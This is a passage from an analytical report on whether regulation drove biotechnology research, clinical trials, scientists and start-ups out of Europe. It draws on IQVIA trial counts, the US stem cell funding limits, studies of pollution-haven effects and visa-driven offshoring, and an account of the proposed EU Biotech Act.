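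Universities can seldom move their trials abroad, so non-commercial trials are a useful comparison for commercial ones. IQVIA's percentages and totals imply that non-commercial trials in the EEA fell by about 23% between 2018 and 2023, and commercial trials by about 29%. We would expect a wider gap if companies had been moving trials abroad on a large scale. Most of the decline seems to have come from something that affected both groups, such as overstretched hospitals, slower approvals or an error in the count.

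### Was the 2023 drop real?

The drop coincided with the switch to the new system. Companies started 29% fewer trials in the EEA in 2023 than in 2022, while trial starts in the rest of the world fell 11% as the boom in Covid research ended. If trial starts in the EEA had fallen at the same rate as elsewhere, there would have been about 155 fewer. There were 399 fewer, so the decline elsewhere doesn't account for about 245 of them.

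IQVIA may not have counted some of the missing trials. Its list of registers includes the EU's old database but not the new portal, which all new European applications had to use from the end of January 2023. IQVIA would still have found trials that the sponsor also entered in the American register, as large international companies usually do. It was more likely to miss small trials in one country, and single-country trials did fall more in 2023, by 34% compared with 26% for other trials. IQVIA also collected its data in April and May 2024 and warned that registers often revise their figures for the latest year.

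A count by Commission staff gives more reason for doubt. Applications under the old and new systems combined stayed broadly stable from 2013 to 2025, averaging 2,895 a year, apart from temporary changes during the pandemic. Some approved trials never begin, so applications don't measure starts exactly, but a collapse in European trials should have reduced applications at least somewhat.

Other evidence suggests that part of the drop was real. IQVIA cites two large Belgian vaccine trial centres that complained of much slower approval under the regulation. According to the Commission's staff, authorisation takes 100 to 120 days in the EU, against about 30 to 60 in the United States and China. The regulation allows up to 50 more days for gene and cell therapies. In May 2022 the EU also began to apply stricter rules for diagnostic tests, which many cancer trials use to select patients. The number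 of cancer trials has fallen in the EEA since 2021 but has held up in the United States.

Comparing the EU with Britain helps to separate these causes. Britain had left the EU and kept its own version of the old directive, but commercial trials there still fell by 23% between 2018 and 2023, more than in France, Italy or Spain. Switzerland did not adopt the new regulation either, and the time needed to set up a trial there rose sharply between 2021 and 2022. The regulation probably made a bad period worse for some sponsors, but it can't be the main cause of the decline, which was just as clear in Britain.

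More recent data suggest that Europe has not regained its share. Europe had 11.6% of industry trials in 2025, according to a review by IQVIA and EFPIA reported in pharmaphorum's *China's rise in clinical trials is gathering pace* (2026). If a gap in the 2023 registers fully explained the drop, the share should have recovered once the data improved. The review may count trials slightly differently from the 2024 study, so the difference between 12% and 11.6% means little. The review also found that the number of industry trials worldwide was close to a record in 2025, so if Europe's share has stayed flat, its number of trials has risen since 2023.

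### Did the missing trials go to China?

If trials moved abroad, China is the obvious candidate for where they went. Its share of commercial trials rose from 5% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, according to Commission figures in the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *Bridging the gap an insight into Europe's biotech proposals*. The new EFPIA review puts China at 22.5% in 2025, ahead of the United States at 19.5%.

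The world total of commercial trials grew by 38% between 2013 and 2023, but by about 19% without China. If the EEA had matched the slower rate, it would have had about 1,535 trials in 2023, compared with 1,772 at the full rate. By this estimate, China's boom accounts for roughly 240 of the 775 trials by which the EEA fell short of 1,772, growth in other countries for about 245, and the fall in the EEA's own number of trials for 290.

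Very little of the growth in China's trials can have come from trials leaving Europe. IQVIA counted 1,412 commercial trials with Chinese sites in 2023, of which 1,194 took place only in China. It says later-stage trials there are often meant to win approval in China or its region, so they may not compete directly with European ones. Chinese companies need such trials whatever the EU's rules are. By 2025 companies based in China sponsored 32% of the world's industry trials, nearly as many as American companies.

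There is little sign that trials moved from the EEA to regions other than China. Between 2018 and 2023 the EEA lost 403 commercial trials, while the total for all regions other than the EEA and China barely changed, going from 5,576 to 5,581. If hundreds of European trials had moved to the United States, Britain or Australia, that total should have grown by much more, unless those countries were losing as many of their own trials.

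This check would miss one kind of movement. Suppose a company plans a cancer trial with 600 patients, half in Europe and half in America. If it drops its German and French hospitals and recruits all 600 in America, Europe loses 300 places to the United States. The register would show one fewer trial in the EEA and no gain anywhere else, because the American count already included the trial.

The published patient numbers don't settle whether trials moved out of Europe. *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (Nedog, 2024) presented IQVIA's results for EFPIA, which announced them as 60,000 fewer trial places for Europeans. The figure is the fall in all patients in trials with at least one European site, wherever those patients live, from about 286,000 in 2018 to 226,000 in 2023. Some of the missing 60,000 would have been Americans or Japanese. In trials held only in the EEA, where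 all the patients must have been in Europe, the number fell by about 19,000.

Regulation is only one of several reasons China attracts clinical trials. Chinese authorities used to take a year or more to approve a trial. Since 2018, a sponsor has been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. IQVIA also points to the public insurer's longer list of reimbursed drugs, which made the Chinese market more valuable, and to the many patients who have not yet been treated for their disease. These patients are easier to recruit, and their results are easier to interpret.

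The next few years may look different from the last ten. In June 2026 a Pfizer executive said the company now believed it could develop drugs three times faster in China, as Fick reported for Reuters. The claim suited EFPIA, which hosted the event where the executive spoke, but a company that believes this has good reason to test new drugs in China first. Western companies can also buy drugs that Chinese companies have already tested. The IQVIA Institute, IQVIA's research arm, found that deals between Chinese and foreign companies reached a record in 2025. When a Western company buys such a drug, a European laboratory might never develop a competing one, so no trial would move out of Europe.

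### Spain and Germany under the same law

The table compares commercial trial starts in individual countries, using IQVIA's figures. A multi-country trial counts once in each country.

| Country | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 491 | 485 | −1% |
| Italy | 378 | 343 | −9% |
| France | 439 | 389 | −11% |
| Germany | 618 | 417 | −33% |
| United Kingdom | 566 | 437 | −23% |
| United States | 1,850 | 1,719 | −7% |
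| Australia | 436 | 444 | +2% |
| China | 727 | 1,412 | +94% |

Spain and Germany had the same EU trial rules throughout, but Germany lost 201 trials while Spain lost six and overtook it as Europe's leading location for trials. IQVIA attributes Germany's decline partly to long contract negotiations between companies and hospitals and to strict data protection, which can slow the search for suitable patients. These obstacles still depend on location, but German institutions largely control them, much as Hesse and Bavaria controlled gene technology permits in the 1980s.

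Spain's speed advantage in starting trials came after approval. In cancer trials run by IQVIA, Spanish hospitals took 301 days to get ready, against an EEA average of 339, and then enrolled the first patient in 41 days instead of 67. The Spanish authority was slower to approve trials, taking 44 days on average compared with 35 across the EEA, and the ethics committees took about as long as elsewhere. Spain had also been the first EU country to adopt the new regulation, and had brought companies, hospitals and authorities together to do it. In 2017 a large trial company made a Barcelona hospital one of its main partners and promised to offer the hospital every trial it ran. Company spending on trials in Spain grew from €479 million in 2012 to €834 million in 2022.

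In IQVIA's cancer trials, the approval steps took only a few days longer in the EEA than in the United States, while preparing the hospitals took 86 days longer. IQVIA concludes that approval times are not the main difference. Its sample includes only trials that it ran itself, most of them approved under the old directive, so its finding does not contradict the Commission's figure of 100 to 120 days for the present system. If both are right, the reform meant to speed up approval may have slowed it down.

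Meeting the deadlines can do little to prevent a fall in trials. Danish authorities decided all 297 applications under the new regulation on time, yet the number of trials in Denmark fell about as much as in the EEA as a whole. Australia has a simple approval process and attracts many companies from abroad, but the number of commercial trials there grew by only 2% in five years. Light rules may have kept trials in Australia, but they did not attract many of those that Europe had lost.

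### How sponsors choose countries

Sponsors care about time because they usually patent a drug before they test it, so a year's delay costs them a year of protected sales. *Factors influencing clinical trial site selection in Europe* (Gehring et al., 2013) surveyed nearly 500 people experienced in choosing or running trial sites. They rated the number of suitable patients, the speed of approval and specialist networks for the disease above costs or government incentives. They also gave great weight to the individual doctors who would run the trial. Speed of approval is the only one of these factors that a law on clinical trials directly controls.

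In the Commission's consultation on its new law, about 70% of respondents saw regulatory barriers in clinical trials or other testing before sale, 77% saw them in market approval, and 67% in expanding production. These figures are not strong evidence against the trial rules, because people who answer such consultations tend to have a complaint, and they complained about every stage to a similar degree. The Commission's staff attribute the fall in Europe's share to several linked factors, including greater regulatory complexity.

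### The Biotech Act

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, which would change the Clinical Trials Regulation again. Authorities would have 75 days to authorise a multi-country trial and 47 days for a trial in one country, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The act would remove the extra 50 days for gene and cell therapies. Countries would rely more on the lead country's assessment, and a sponsor could reuse the same core documents for every trial of a drug.

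None of this is law yet. In June 2026 the health ministers held a first debate on the regulation that contains the trial rules, and most of them wanted faster procedures. They agreed a position only on a companion directive about modified micro-organisms and donated organs. Committees of the European Parliament are due to take up the proposal in December 2026. The EU's data protection authorities broadly support the proposal but have asked for stronger safeguards for patients' data, according to another law firm's summary, Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026).

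National authorities in 23 EU countries have joined FAST-EU, a pilot scheme that puts selected trials on a faster track under the existing regulation, without waiting for the new law. If the pilot succeeds, authorities could have shortened much of the delay by changing how they worked, without new legislation.

The Commission expects the act to bring 10% to 30% more trials to the EU, according to its *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026). That estimate rests on a survey of companies, academics and governments, most of whom want faster approval. Even a 30% increase on the 997 commercial trials of 2023 would make 1,296, almost exactly the number in 2013. Europe's share of the world's trials would be lower than in 2013, at about 16%, because the number elsewhere has grown since then.

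The EU also aims for 500 additional multi-country trials by the end of 2030, about 25 a quarter. In the first three months of 2026, authorities approved 19 more than the historical average, according to Walder Wyss' *European Medicines Agency* (2026). One quarter is too short to judge by. Like the older counts, this one also doesn't show whether an additional trial would otherwise have run without European patients or not have run at all.

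## Did scientists and young biotechnology companies leave because of the rules?

A country can lose scientists and companies as well as laboratories and trials. Scientists can emigrate, a start-up can move its headquarters or go public on a foreign stock exchange, and a foreign company can buy a European one. Only emigration necessarily moves the people who do the research, although critics of Europe's rules often treat all of these as one exodus. A start-up in Munich can become an American company on paper, list in New York and then be sold to a Swiss owner while its scientists keep working in the same laboratory.

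### Did thousands of biotechnologists leave Germany?

In the foreword to *Reversal of Fortune?*, Silvia and a colleague write that thousands of biotechnology entrepreneurs left Germany because of the 1990 Genetic Engineering Act. They give no count or source. The claim can't be literally true, because even two thousand German founders would have outnumbered the roughly 1,270 American companies that did biotechnology research in 1998.

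Miller (1996), in *Deja vu all over again*, a polemic against German policy, wrote that many scientists had left and that some who stayed ran their field trials abroad. "Many" could mean dozens or thousands. The trade magazine Start Up later reported, in *Reversing the Flow of the German Brain Drain*, that restrictive policies had sent scientists to American companies and that some were beginning to trickle back.

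Times Higher Education reported that 5,000 German academics from all fields left for the United States each year and that a third did not return. At that rate, nearly 17,000 would have left for good in ten years, quite possibly including 2,000 biotechnologists. Those biotechnologists would be only 12% of the total, and their departure could be explained without a gene technology law. Physicists were leaving too, including Wolfgang Ketterle, who went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1990 and stayed. Physics World cites higher pay and more research money as reasons for such moves, and the emigrants whom Stafford interviewed for *Brain drain anger* had left Germany to find jobs.

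Other figures suggest that more scientists came back. A study for the German Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, found that 85% of its scientists who went abroad returned, according to Times Higher Education (2004). A researcher on the study told the magazine The Scientist, in *German brains not draining*, that some earlier studies had mistakenly looked only at scientists already abroad. If 100 researchers leave every year, 85 for two years and 15 for thirty, there will be 170 temporary emigrants and 450 permanent ones abroad at any given time. A survey of Germans abroad would then find that 73% had left for good, although only 15% of those who leave do so.

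*German study bucks the brain drain theory*, in Times Higher Education, quotes a gloomier figure that the European Commission had given: 75% of EU citizens who earned American doctorates between 1991 and 2000 had no specific plans to return. Some may have returned anyway, and students who take a whole degree abroad probably have weaker ties to home than researchers who go for a year or two.

Evidence that the rules drove biotechnologists out would have to show that they left more often than physicists, or returned less often. An average for all fields can't show that. Scientists can also go abroad for scientific reasons unrelated to regulation. Domdey, the Munich biochemist, went to California because Germany offered no chance to learn molecular biology, came back in 1984, and says German researchers generally return once they have gained experience.

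The evidence is even weaker for plant scientists. Miller wrote the article before the 1998 moratorium, and the Genetic Literacy Project republished it eight days before the 2018 court ruling on gene editing, so it is not evidence of what happened after either event. The 140 European jobs lost when BASF left in 2012 are also weak evidence, because not all of them were scientists' jobs.

### The American limits on stem cell funding

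American policy on embryonic stem cells is a better test, because researchers compared the affected scientists with others. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to work on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). Privately funded research stayed legal.

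The limit still mattered a great deal because the federal government pays for most basic medical research at American universities. Bush had spoken of more than sixty eligible stem-cell lines, but five years later there were only 21, as Levine noted in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006). A Californian institute director explained in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that scientists who worked on other lines generally could not use buildings or equipment funded by federal grants.

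The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California for Britain in 2001. He blamed political uncertainty, and had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. The German chemical companies had similarly made their plans before parliament passed the 1990 act.

Levine, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, surveyed 365 stem cell scientists in late 2005 and 1,029 other biomedical researchers a few months later. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem cell laboratory heads were also 5.3 times more likely to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year, according to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006).

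That last figure is weak evidence of an exodus. BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating* notes Levine's warning that the scientists had reported too few foreign offers to support firm conclusions. An offer also doesn't mean that a scientist moved, and universities abroad had reason to recruit in a promising new field regardless of US policy.

Many of the offers came from within the United States. California accounted for 34% of the stem cell scientists' offers but only 11% of the other researchers'. Its voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, though the state had not yet paid out any of it when Levine ran the survey. Levine thought California had helped to keep scientists in the country. But when given a list of reasons to move, 37% of laboratory heads put the strength of their future collaborators first, and 15% chose state funding.

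*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) separately counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. It did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but only stem cell research faced the funding limit. If the American position weakened in stem cells and not in RNA interference, the limit was the likely reason.

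American stem cell output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 but averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The recovery began before much state money had arrived. The country's 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work in laboratories separate from anything paid for with federal money. Output from Americans who wrote papers with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001.

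The funding limit may not have been the only cause of the decline. Output was already down by about half in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists. Their method also compares American output with other countries' output, so any extra growth abroad widens the gap. South Korea, Singapore and Israel were supporting the research much more openly. Some of their growth may have replaced American work, but we can't tell how much from the figures.

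### Funding limits and prohibitions

Scientists under a funding limit can continue at home if they find other funding. Harvard could do this but many poorer universities could not, so in the long run the policy probably did more to change which Americans did the research than to move it abroad.

A prohibition removes that option, as Hoechst found in Hesse. Scientists whose work is illegal can change subject or go abroad, so a ban should cause more emigration and a slower recovery than a funding limit. The 2001 policy can't confirm this because it wasn't a ban.

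Some American states came closer to a ban. Louisiana and South Dakota, for instance, had laws that stopped scientists from creating new embryonic cell lines. Levine asked laboratory heads to rate how likely they were to leave their institution, on a scale from one to ten. Working in a restrictive state raised the rating by 1.1 points for stem cell scientists, after allowing for age, tenure and other differences, but had no clear effect on other biomedical researchers. This suggests bans make people want to leave. But these scientists could move to a permissive state, which is much easier than moving from Germany to America.

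When Bush withheld public money from stem cell research, private donors could replace it. Europe's moratorium on GM crops drove away private money, and universities were too short of funds to replace it. So we should not expect European plant research to have recovered as American stem cell research did.

### Headquarters that moved while the laboratories stayed

Figures on start-ups are easier to find, but they rarely measure research. Between 2008 and 2021, founders in Europe started 147 companies that reached a value of over $1 billion. According to the *Draghi report* on European competitiveness (2024), 40 of them (27%) moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The count covers all industries, not just biotechnology.

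The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 interviews with founders and executives of digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology companies that had moved all or part of their operations out of the EU. Its definition of relocation is much wider than moving a laboratory and includes moving a holding company or a sales department. Every company interviewed had kept its technical and research work in the EU. Mind the Bridge's *Scaleup Migration* describes the same pattern, estimating that about 14% of Europe's growing young companies have their headquarters abroad and substantial operations at home.

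These interviews are good evidence that a company can move its headquarters without moving its laboratories, but weaker evidence that research seldom follows. Companies that had left completely may have been harder to find, or less interested in talking to a European bank. A company with American managers may also build its next laboratory in America, which would be diversion. The bank warns that no reliable tool tracks start-ups' moves between countries and that existing studies often rely on inaccurate sources.

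### Capital, customers or rules?

The founders moved mainly for access to customers and money. They also wanted more flexible regulation, which for them included a single European form of company, better tax treatment, easier hiring across borders and faster ways to test new technology. Only the last resembles the disputes over gene technology permits and clinical trials. Draghi, too, emphasises American venture capital and the large American market, but he also argues that the EU's regulatory burden favours big companies over young ones, as Legal Dive reports.

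Lack of capital can on its own lead a company to move its headquarters. CEPA's *Europe births tech unicorns only to see them leave* describes foreign investors who take control of a European company and then want it to move. Biotechnology start-ups are especially vulnerable because they need outside money for years before they can sell anything. Between 2015 and mid-2025, EU companies received 7% of the world's venture capital for health biotechnology, compared with 14% for Chinese companies and 63% for American ones, according to EFPIA's *Illustrating the declining attractiveness of Europe as an investment location* (2026). OECD's *Biotech startups in Europe* (2026) ranks the EU among the world leaders in basic biotechnology research but finds that it trails in start-ups, patents and venture capital.

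Stock market listings show the same shortage. EFPIA reports that 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that have gone public since 2020 listed outside the EU. Some chose New York, including Agomab, which listed on Nasdaq in early 2026 (European Biotechnology, 2026), but the 66 may include companies that listed in London or Zurich, which are also outside the EU.

Safety rules probably don't explain these listings. A company needs the same permits for its European laboratory and trials whether it lists on Nasdaq or in Frankfurt. Stefan Oelrich, EFPIA's president, asked for "the equivalent of a Nasdaq in Europe", according to Euronews' *EU pharma chief calls for European Nasdaq to boost biotech innovation* (2025). In *An agenda for action*, EFPIA also blames the scarcity and caution of large European investors such as pension funds.

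Rules might still be the underlying cause if they made European companies a bad investment. Price controls are an unlikely explanation, because a Munich start-up can sell its drug in America at American prices. Slow trials are a more plausible one, because delay uses up a young company's money, although the company can run its trials abroad.

Germany's brief boom shows how much capital matters. In March 2000, two German start-ups that had come out of the BioRegio contest were about to announce that they were buying American companies. BioCentury's *Go West, mein Herr* (2000) attributes the deals to the easy capital and high valuations available in Germany the year before.

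### When a foreign company buys a European one

Foreign takeovers are the hardest of these movements to interpret. The Swiss company Novartis bought the German biotechnology company MorphoSys (European Biotechnology, *Winter Edition*, 2025). Such a purchase changes who owns the research but not necessarily where it happens. Bayer and Schering, for example, kept laboratories in California after buying American companies.

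Buyers sometimes want only a company's drug and may then close its laboratory. The number of takeovers would therefore be a poor measure of lost research unless someone also followed each site for several years.

Even a closure would not prove that European rules were to blame, since companies also close laboratories they have bought in America. Better evidence would be a buyer that closed a European laboratory and moved its project to a country with lighter rules, while keeping similar laboratories it had bought in that country.

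## Under what conditions did regulation move research?

Relocation was not the main outcome in any of the European cases. The clearest examples are small, such as the group that Pfizer planned to move from Freiburg to Britain and some of BASF's plant biotechnology posts. Far more research ended, or grew faster in other countries, than moved. The table compares the circumstances of the cases, and its entries for strictness, uncertainty and cost are rough judgements.

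| Case | Rule applied to | Strictness | Legal uncertainty | Home market lost | Ready destination | Cost of moving | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German drug biotechnology, 1980s | Laboratories and factories | Moderate | High | No | United States, France, Belgium | Moderate | Diversion |
| GM crops, from 1998 | Sales and field trials | Very high | High | Yes | The Americas, but not for crops bred for Europe | Low for large companies, high for small ones | Cancellation |
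| Gene editing, from 2018 | Sales and field trials | High | Low | Mostly | United States, later Britain | As for GM crops | Probably cancellation, but nobody has counted |
| Drug pricing | Sales | Moderate | Low | No, but it earned less | United States | High | Share loss, some diversion |
| Clinical trials, from 2004 | Trial sites | Moderate | Moderate | No | Many countries | Low | Share loss |

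Companies mostly cancelled research when they lost their home market. When they kept it, they mostly put new work abroad, or research grew faster elsewhere. But five cases are too few to separate the effects of so many conditions, especially as BASF and Bayer each appear in two. Economists have asked similar questions about pollution rules, work visas and the location of laboratories, using data on many more companies.

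### Rules that apply where the work is done

German drug companies could avoid Hesse's politicians by working in France and still sell to German patients. The EU's clinical trial rules also applied only to work done in Europe. Moving a trial costs much less than moving a laboratory, yet there is little sign that trials moved in large numbers. A rule that depends on where the work is done gives companies a reason to leave, but that reason may be too weak to make many of them do so.

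Pollution rules are the best-studied rules of this kind. A factory in Ohio has to meet American air standards, but a factory abroad can sell to the same customers without doing so. The pollution haven hypothesis is that polluting industries will therefore move to countries with lax rules.

*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) tested whether stricter rules push companies abroad, using data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Amendments to the Clean Air Act tightened the rules much more for some companies than for others, which made comparison possible. The rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, although we would expect them to if lax rules were the main attraction.

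Studies of European carbon prices disagree. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) compared the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, 261 of which had to take part in the EU's carbon market. It found no shift of emissions out of Europe and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause one.

*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) did find a shift. It estimated emissions around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of multinationals that also operated in Europe. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around French-owned sites in Africa rose about 2.4% more than those around German-owned ones. Companies that faced higher European carbon prices also cut investment and jobs in Europe, while their worldwide totals did not change significantly.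 This suggests that much of the lost investment moved abroad, though the lack of a significant change in the totals is weak evidence that everything lost in Europe reappeared elsewhere. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used emissions that companies reported in a survey, which Känzig and colleagues warn may be too low.

*Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (Chiappini and Gerard, 2025) rates the climate policies of 111 countries and reports the largest estimate. A country with a rating one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a country and the average) had 22.3% less foreign investment. The effect was weaker in rich countries. The investment figures include banks and insurers, which climate laws hardly affect, so other changes in the same countries may explain part of the result.

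*A meta-analysis of FDI and environmental regulations* (Rezza, 2015) attributes the contradictory findings in this field to differences in data and methods. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017), concludes that strict rules can reduce jobs and affect where companies build plants, especially in polluting industries, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production.

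Activity can also shift abroad without any company moving. *Pollution Havens* (2022) cites four studies that found stricter American rules increased US net imports, which can happen when foreign producers expand while American ones shrink. Similarly, a Chinese company might develop a drug that a European company had given up, and a study that followed only the European company would miss the shift.

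### A leakage rate for skilled work

Laboratories depend on people more than factories do, so a study of American work visas is a closer comparison. In 2004 the United States lowered its limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire foreign graduates to work there. Companies that depended more on these visas then increased their staff abroad by 27% more than companies that depended on them less, according to *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

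*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2020) shows by two methods that companies hired more people abroad when they could not get visas for foreign workers. One method uses the lotteries that allocated visas in years of high demand, when chance determined which companies got fewer. On average, a multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9.

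If the United States lost one job for every visa refused, the leakage rate was 40% for the average multinational and 90% for the most international ones. The true rates may be higher, because companies probably gave some of the jobs to Americans. If the government refused 100 visas and companies filled 30 of the posts with Americans, the country would lose 70 jobs, and 40 hires abroad would make the leakage rate 57%.

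This result shows that a location-based rule can send a good deal of skilled work abroad, but mostly by diverting hiring. The companies hired at existing foreign offices or opened new ones, and did not need to close anything in America. A visa refusal also differs from a safety rule because it denies the company a worker but leaves the work legal.

### Approval that nobody can predict

In the 1980s Boehringer Mannheim waited a few months for a permit in Bavaria, while Hoechst waited years for one in Hesse. Weber and colleagues point out that a biotechnology product needed at least 10 to 20 years of research and development, much longer than the time between elections. A company in a state that often changed its government could expect to deal with several governments before the product earned anything.

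Their best evidence that this mattered comes from 1995, when the federal law had been in force for years. Schering did not try to build a factory in Berlin to start producing its drug Betaseron, partly because left-wing and right-wing coalitions alternated there. It paid Boehringer Ingelheim to make the drug at an existing plant in Baden-Württemberg, where the government was stable. Kellogg Insight reports that the large chemical groups also shifted biotechnology investment to conservative regions. In both cases, though, the work stayed in Germany.

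Companies that worked on GM crops complained about uncertainty too, but they lost their market at the same time, so we can't tell which did more damage. The 2018 court ruling on gene editing made the law clearer, but a sizeable minority of breeders still said they had stopped or cut back their research. This is evidence that a strict enough rule can end research even when it is clear.

Chiappini and Gerard's results support both views. They split their rating into the climate laws and treaties a country had adopted and how far its emissions were below the level expected for its mix of industries. Only the laws and treaties were linked to lower investment. Chiappini and Gerard think investors treat a new law as a sign of future costs, which would mean that expectations matter more than present burdens. But a published law is also fairly clear, and it was still linked to lower investment. The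 link appeared only in the stricter three-fifths of countries, so mild rules may do little harm.

Expectations could also explain why companies in the study by Känzig and colleagues hardly shifted work to European countries with lower carbon prices. The researchers suggest that companies expected prices across Europe to converge. It makes little sense to move a factory to escape a difference that will soon disappear. Hoechst did go to neighboring France and Belgium, but it had a subsidiary there.

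The German drug industry is the only case where similar companies can be compared under predictable and unpredictable authorities. The claim that unpredictability moves research therefore rests mainly on six companies, which also differed in other ways.

### Products that need a local market or local tests

A company that can sell a product only in Europe gains little by developing it elsewhere, so BASF dropped the crops it had designed for European fields. The decline in clinical trials followed a similar pattern, with almost all of it in trials confined to one European country. A sponsor that runs a large trial in many countries, or wants European doctors to know its drug, has more reason to include some European hospitals.

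But BASF also moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to America, and drug companies shifted research towards the more profitable American market. Neither move let the companies avoid European rules on sales. Companies may simply want their researchers near their customers.

*Here or There?* (Thursby and Thursby, 2006), a survey for a committee of the US National Academies, supports this explanation. Thursby and Thursby asked research managers at more than 200 multinationals, mostly American and western European, how they chose where to put research. The managers ranked being close to highly qualified researchers first and being close to customers second, ahead of universities. For sites in emerging economies such as China or India, their most important reason was the country's growth potential.

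A rule that shrinks the European market can therefore move research in the long run by making Europe less attractive for new laboratories. We should expect new research to go elsewhere rather than existing sites to close, as happened in drug research.

### A rival location that already has the skills

In every case in the table, another country was ready to take at least some of the work, so the table can't show what companies would have done without that option. Crops bred for Europe come closest to showing this. There was nowhere else to grow them for sale, and companies mostly gave them up.

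The visa study offers some support from outside biotechnology, since companies seem to have gone where they could find staff. The new foreign jobs were concentrated in Canada, India and China. In an earlier version of the study, Glennon (2019) notes that a shortage of software skills had already led American multinationals to countries with many suitable engineers.

Skills abroad can also attract research when the rules at home are no longer a problem. *Shareholder value, management culture and production regimes*, a study of Hoechst, Bayer and BASF from the mid-1990s, suggests that large drug companies may eventually withdraw their research from Germany because American institutions suit them better. By then parliament had loosened the gene technology law.

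Thursby and Thursby asked the managers about 143 recent or planned sites abroad and 92 in their home countries. In developed countries, the quality of researchers and the protection of patents and other intellectual property mattered most. Few managers chose a country for its light rules. For foreign sites in developed countries, only five managers, about a tenth, said both that the country had few restrictions and that this was important. For sites at home, 20 of 89 did, so light rules may do more to keep research at home than to attract it from abroad.

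This is only moderate evidence that regulation matters little. The survey covered 15 industries, most of which had nothing like Germany's dispute over gene technology. It also recorded companies' reasons for choosing a country, but not for rejecting others, and BASF's move to the Boston area shows that these reasons can differ.

Skills and light rules together do not always attract research. Australia has both, but it attracted few of the clinical trials that Europe lost. The two Boehringer companies licensed American discoveries instead of moving to where the skills were.

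### Companies with other places to invest

Weber and colleagues argue that companies under pressure look first for alternatives close to what they already do. The chemical groups had such alternatives, but the Boehringer companies did not. Hoechst made a very large acquisition in ceramics in 1985, soon after it got a new chief executive. The German company Merck of Darmstadt, which is separate from the American Merck, was also diversified and based in Hesse, and it too had little success with biotechnology products.

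If Hoechst spent on ceramics what it would have spent on biotechnology, the research was cancelled rather than moved. Having other businesses therefore explains why some companies gave up more easily, but not why others went abroad. The evidence for this condition comes only from the German case. BASF does not fit it well, because in 2012 it still had large chemical businesses to invest in but kept its plant biotechnology.

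Owning a foreign site better explains why work went abroad. Hoechst and Bayer expanded at foreign sites they already owned, while Schering, which had no significant foreign subsidiary, at first largely stayed out of commercial biotechnology. In the visa study, the most international companies replaced more than twice as many of the lost workers abroad as the average multinational did. The European plant breeders with no site abroad were the least likely to resume their cancelled research.

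A rule may therefore affect two companies in the same industry differently. Suppose Germany bans a type of experiment. A multinational with a laboratory in Boston can move the experiment there next month. A start-up whose only laboratory is in Munich has to raise money, find a building and hire a team abroad, and may run out of funds before it can move, and cancel the project.

### Work that can be split into parts

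A sponsor can replace a hospital in Hamburg with one in Sydney without moving the scientists who designed the trial. If ease of relocation were enough for regulation to push research abroad, clinical trials should have moved more than any other kind of research, but there is little sign that they did.

In Glennon's 2019 version, the effect of the visa limit was concentrated in companies that spent heavily on research and sold services they could supply from abroad. Software work, for example, can be divided between offices. Thursby and Thursby found that sites in emerging economies devoted about 22% of their effort to new science, compared with over 45% at home and in other developed countries. Companies may find familiar work easier to hand over, but the managers also complained about weak protection for inventions in emerging economies, which is another reason to keep new science at home.

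Some research is hard to divide, as Bayer found with its scattered American units. Weber and colleagues also describe how Boehringer Ingelheim avoided this mistake. When it reorganised in the early 1990s, it concentrated its drug research at its headquarters in Ingelheim but left biotechnology research in Biberach and Vienna, where it already had biotechnology production.

### What held laboratories in place

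More than 75% of the managers in Thursby and Thursby's survey said the site they described was part of an expansion of research. They called fewer than 30% of the sites relocations, and companies relocated research within their home country more often than abroad. The survey covered only the sites managers considered most important, so smaller laboratories may move more often.

Researchers are one reason laboratories stay. Glennon cites a large literature showing that colleagues often have to work near each other because they pass on much of what they know in person. If part of a team refuses to move, the company loses some of that knowledge, even if it can hire equally good scientists at the new site. Universities are another reason, because a company that moves its laboratory can't take the local university with it. In developed countries, managers ranked the expertise of university staff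 and the ease of working with them just behind the quality of researchers and the protection of inventions.

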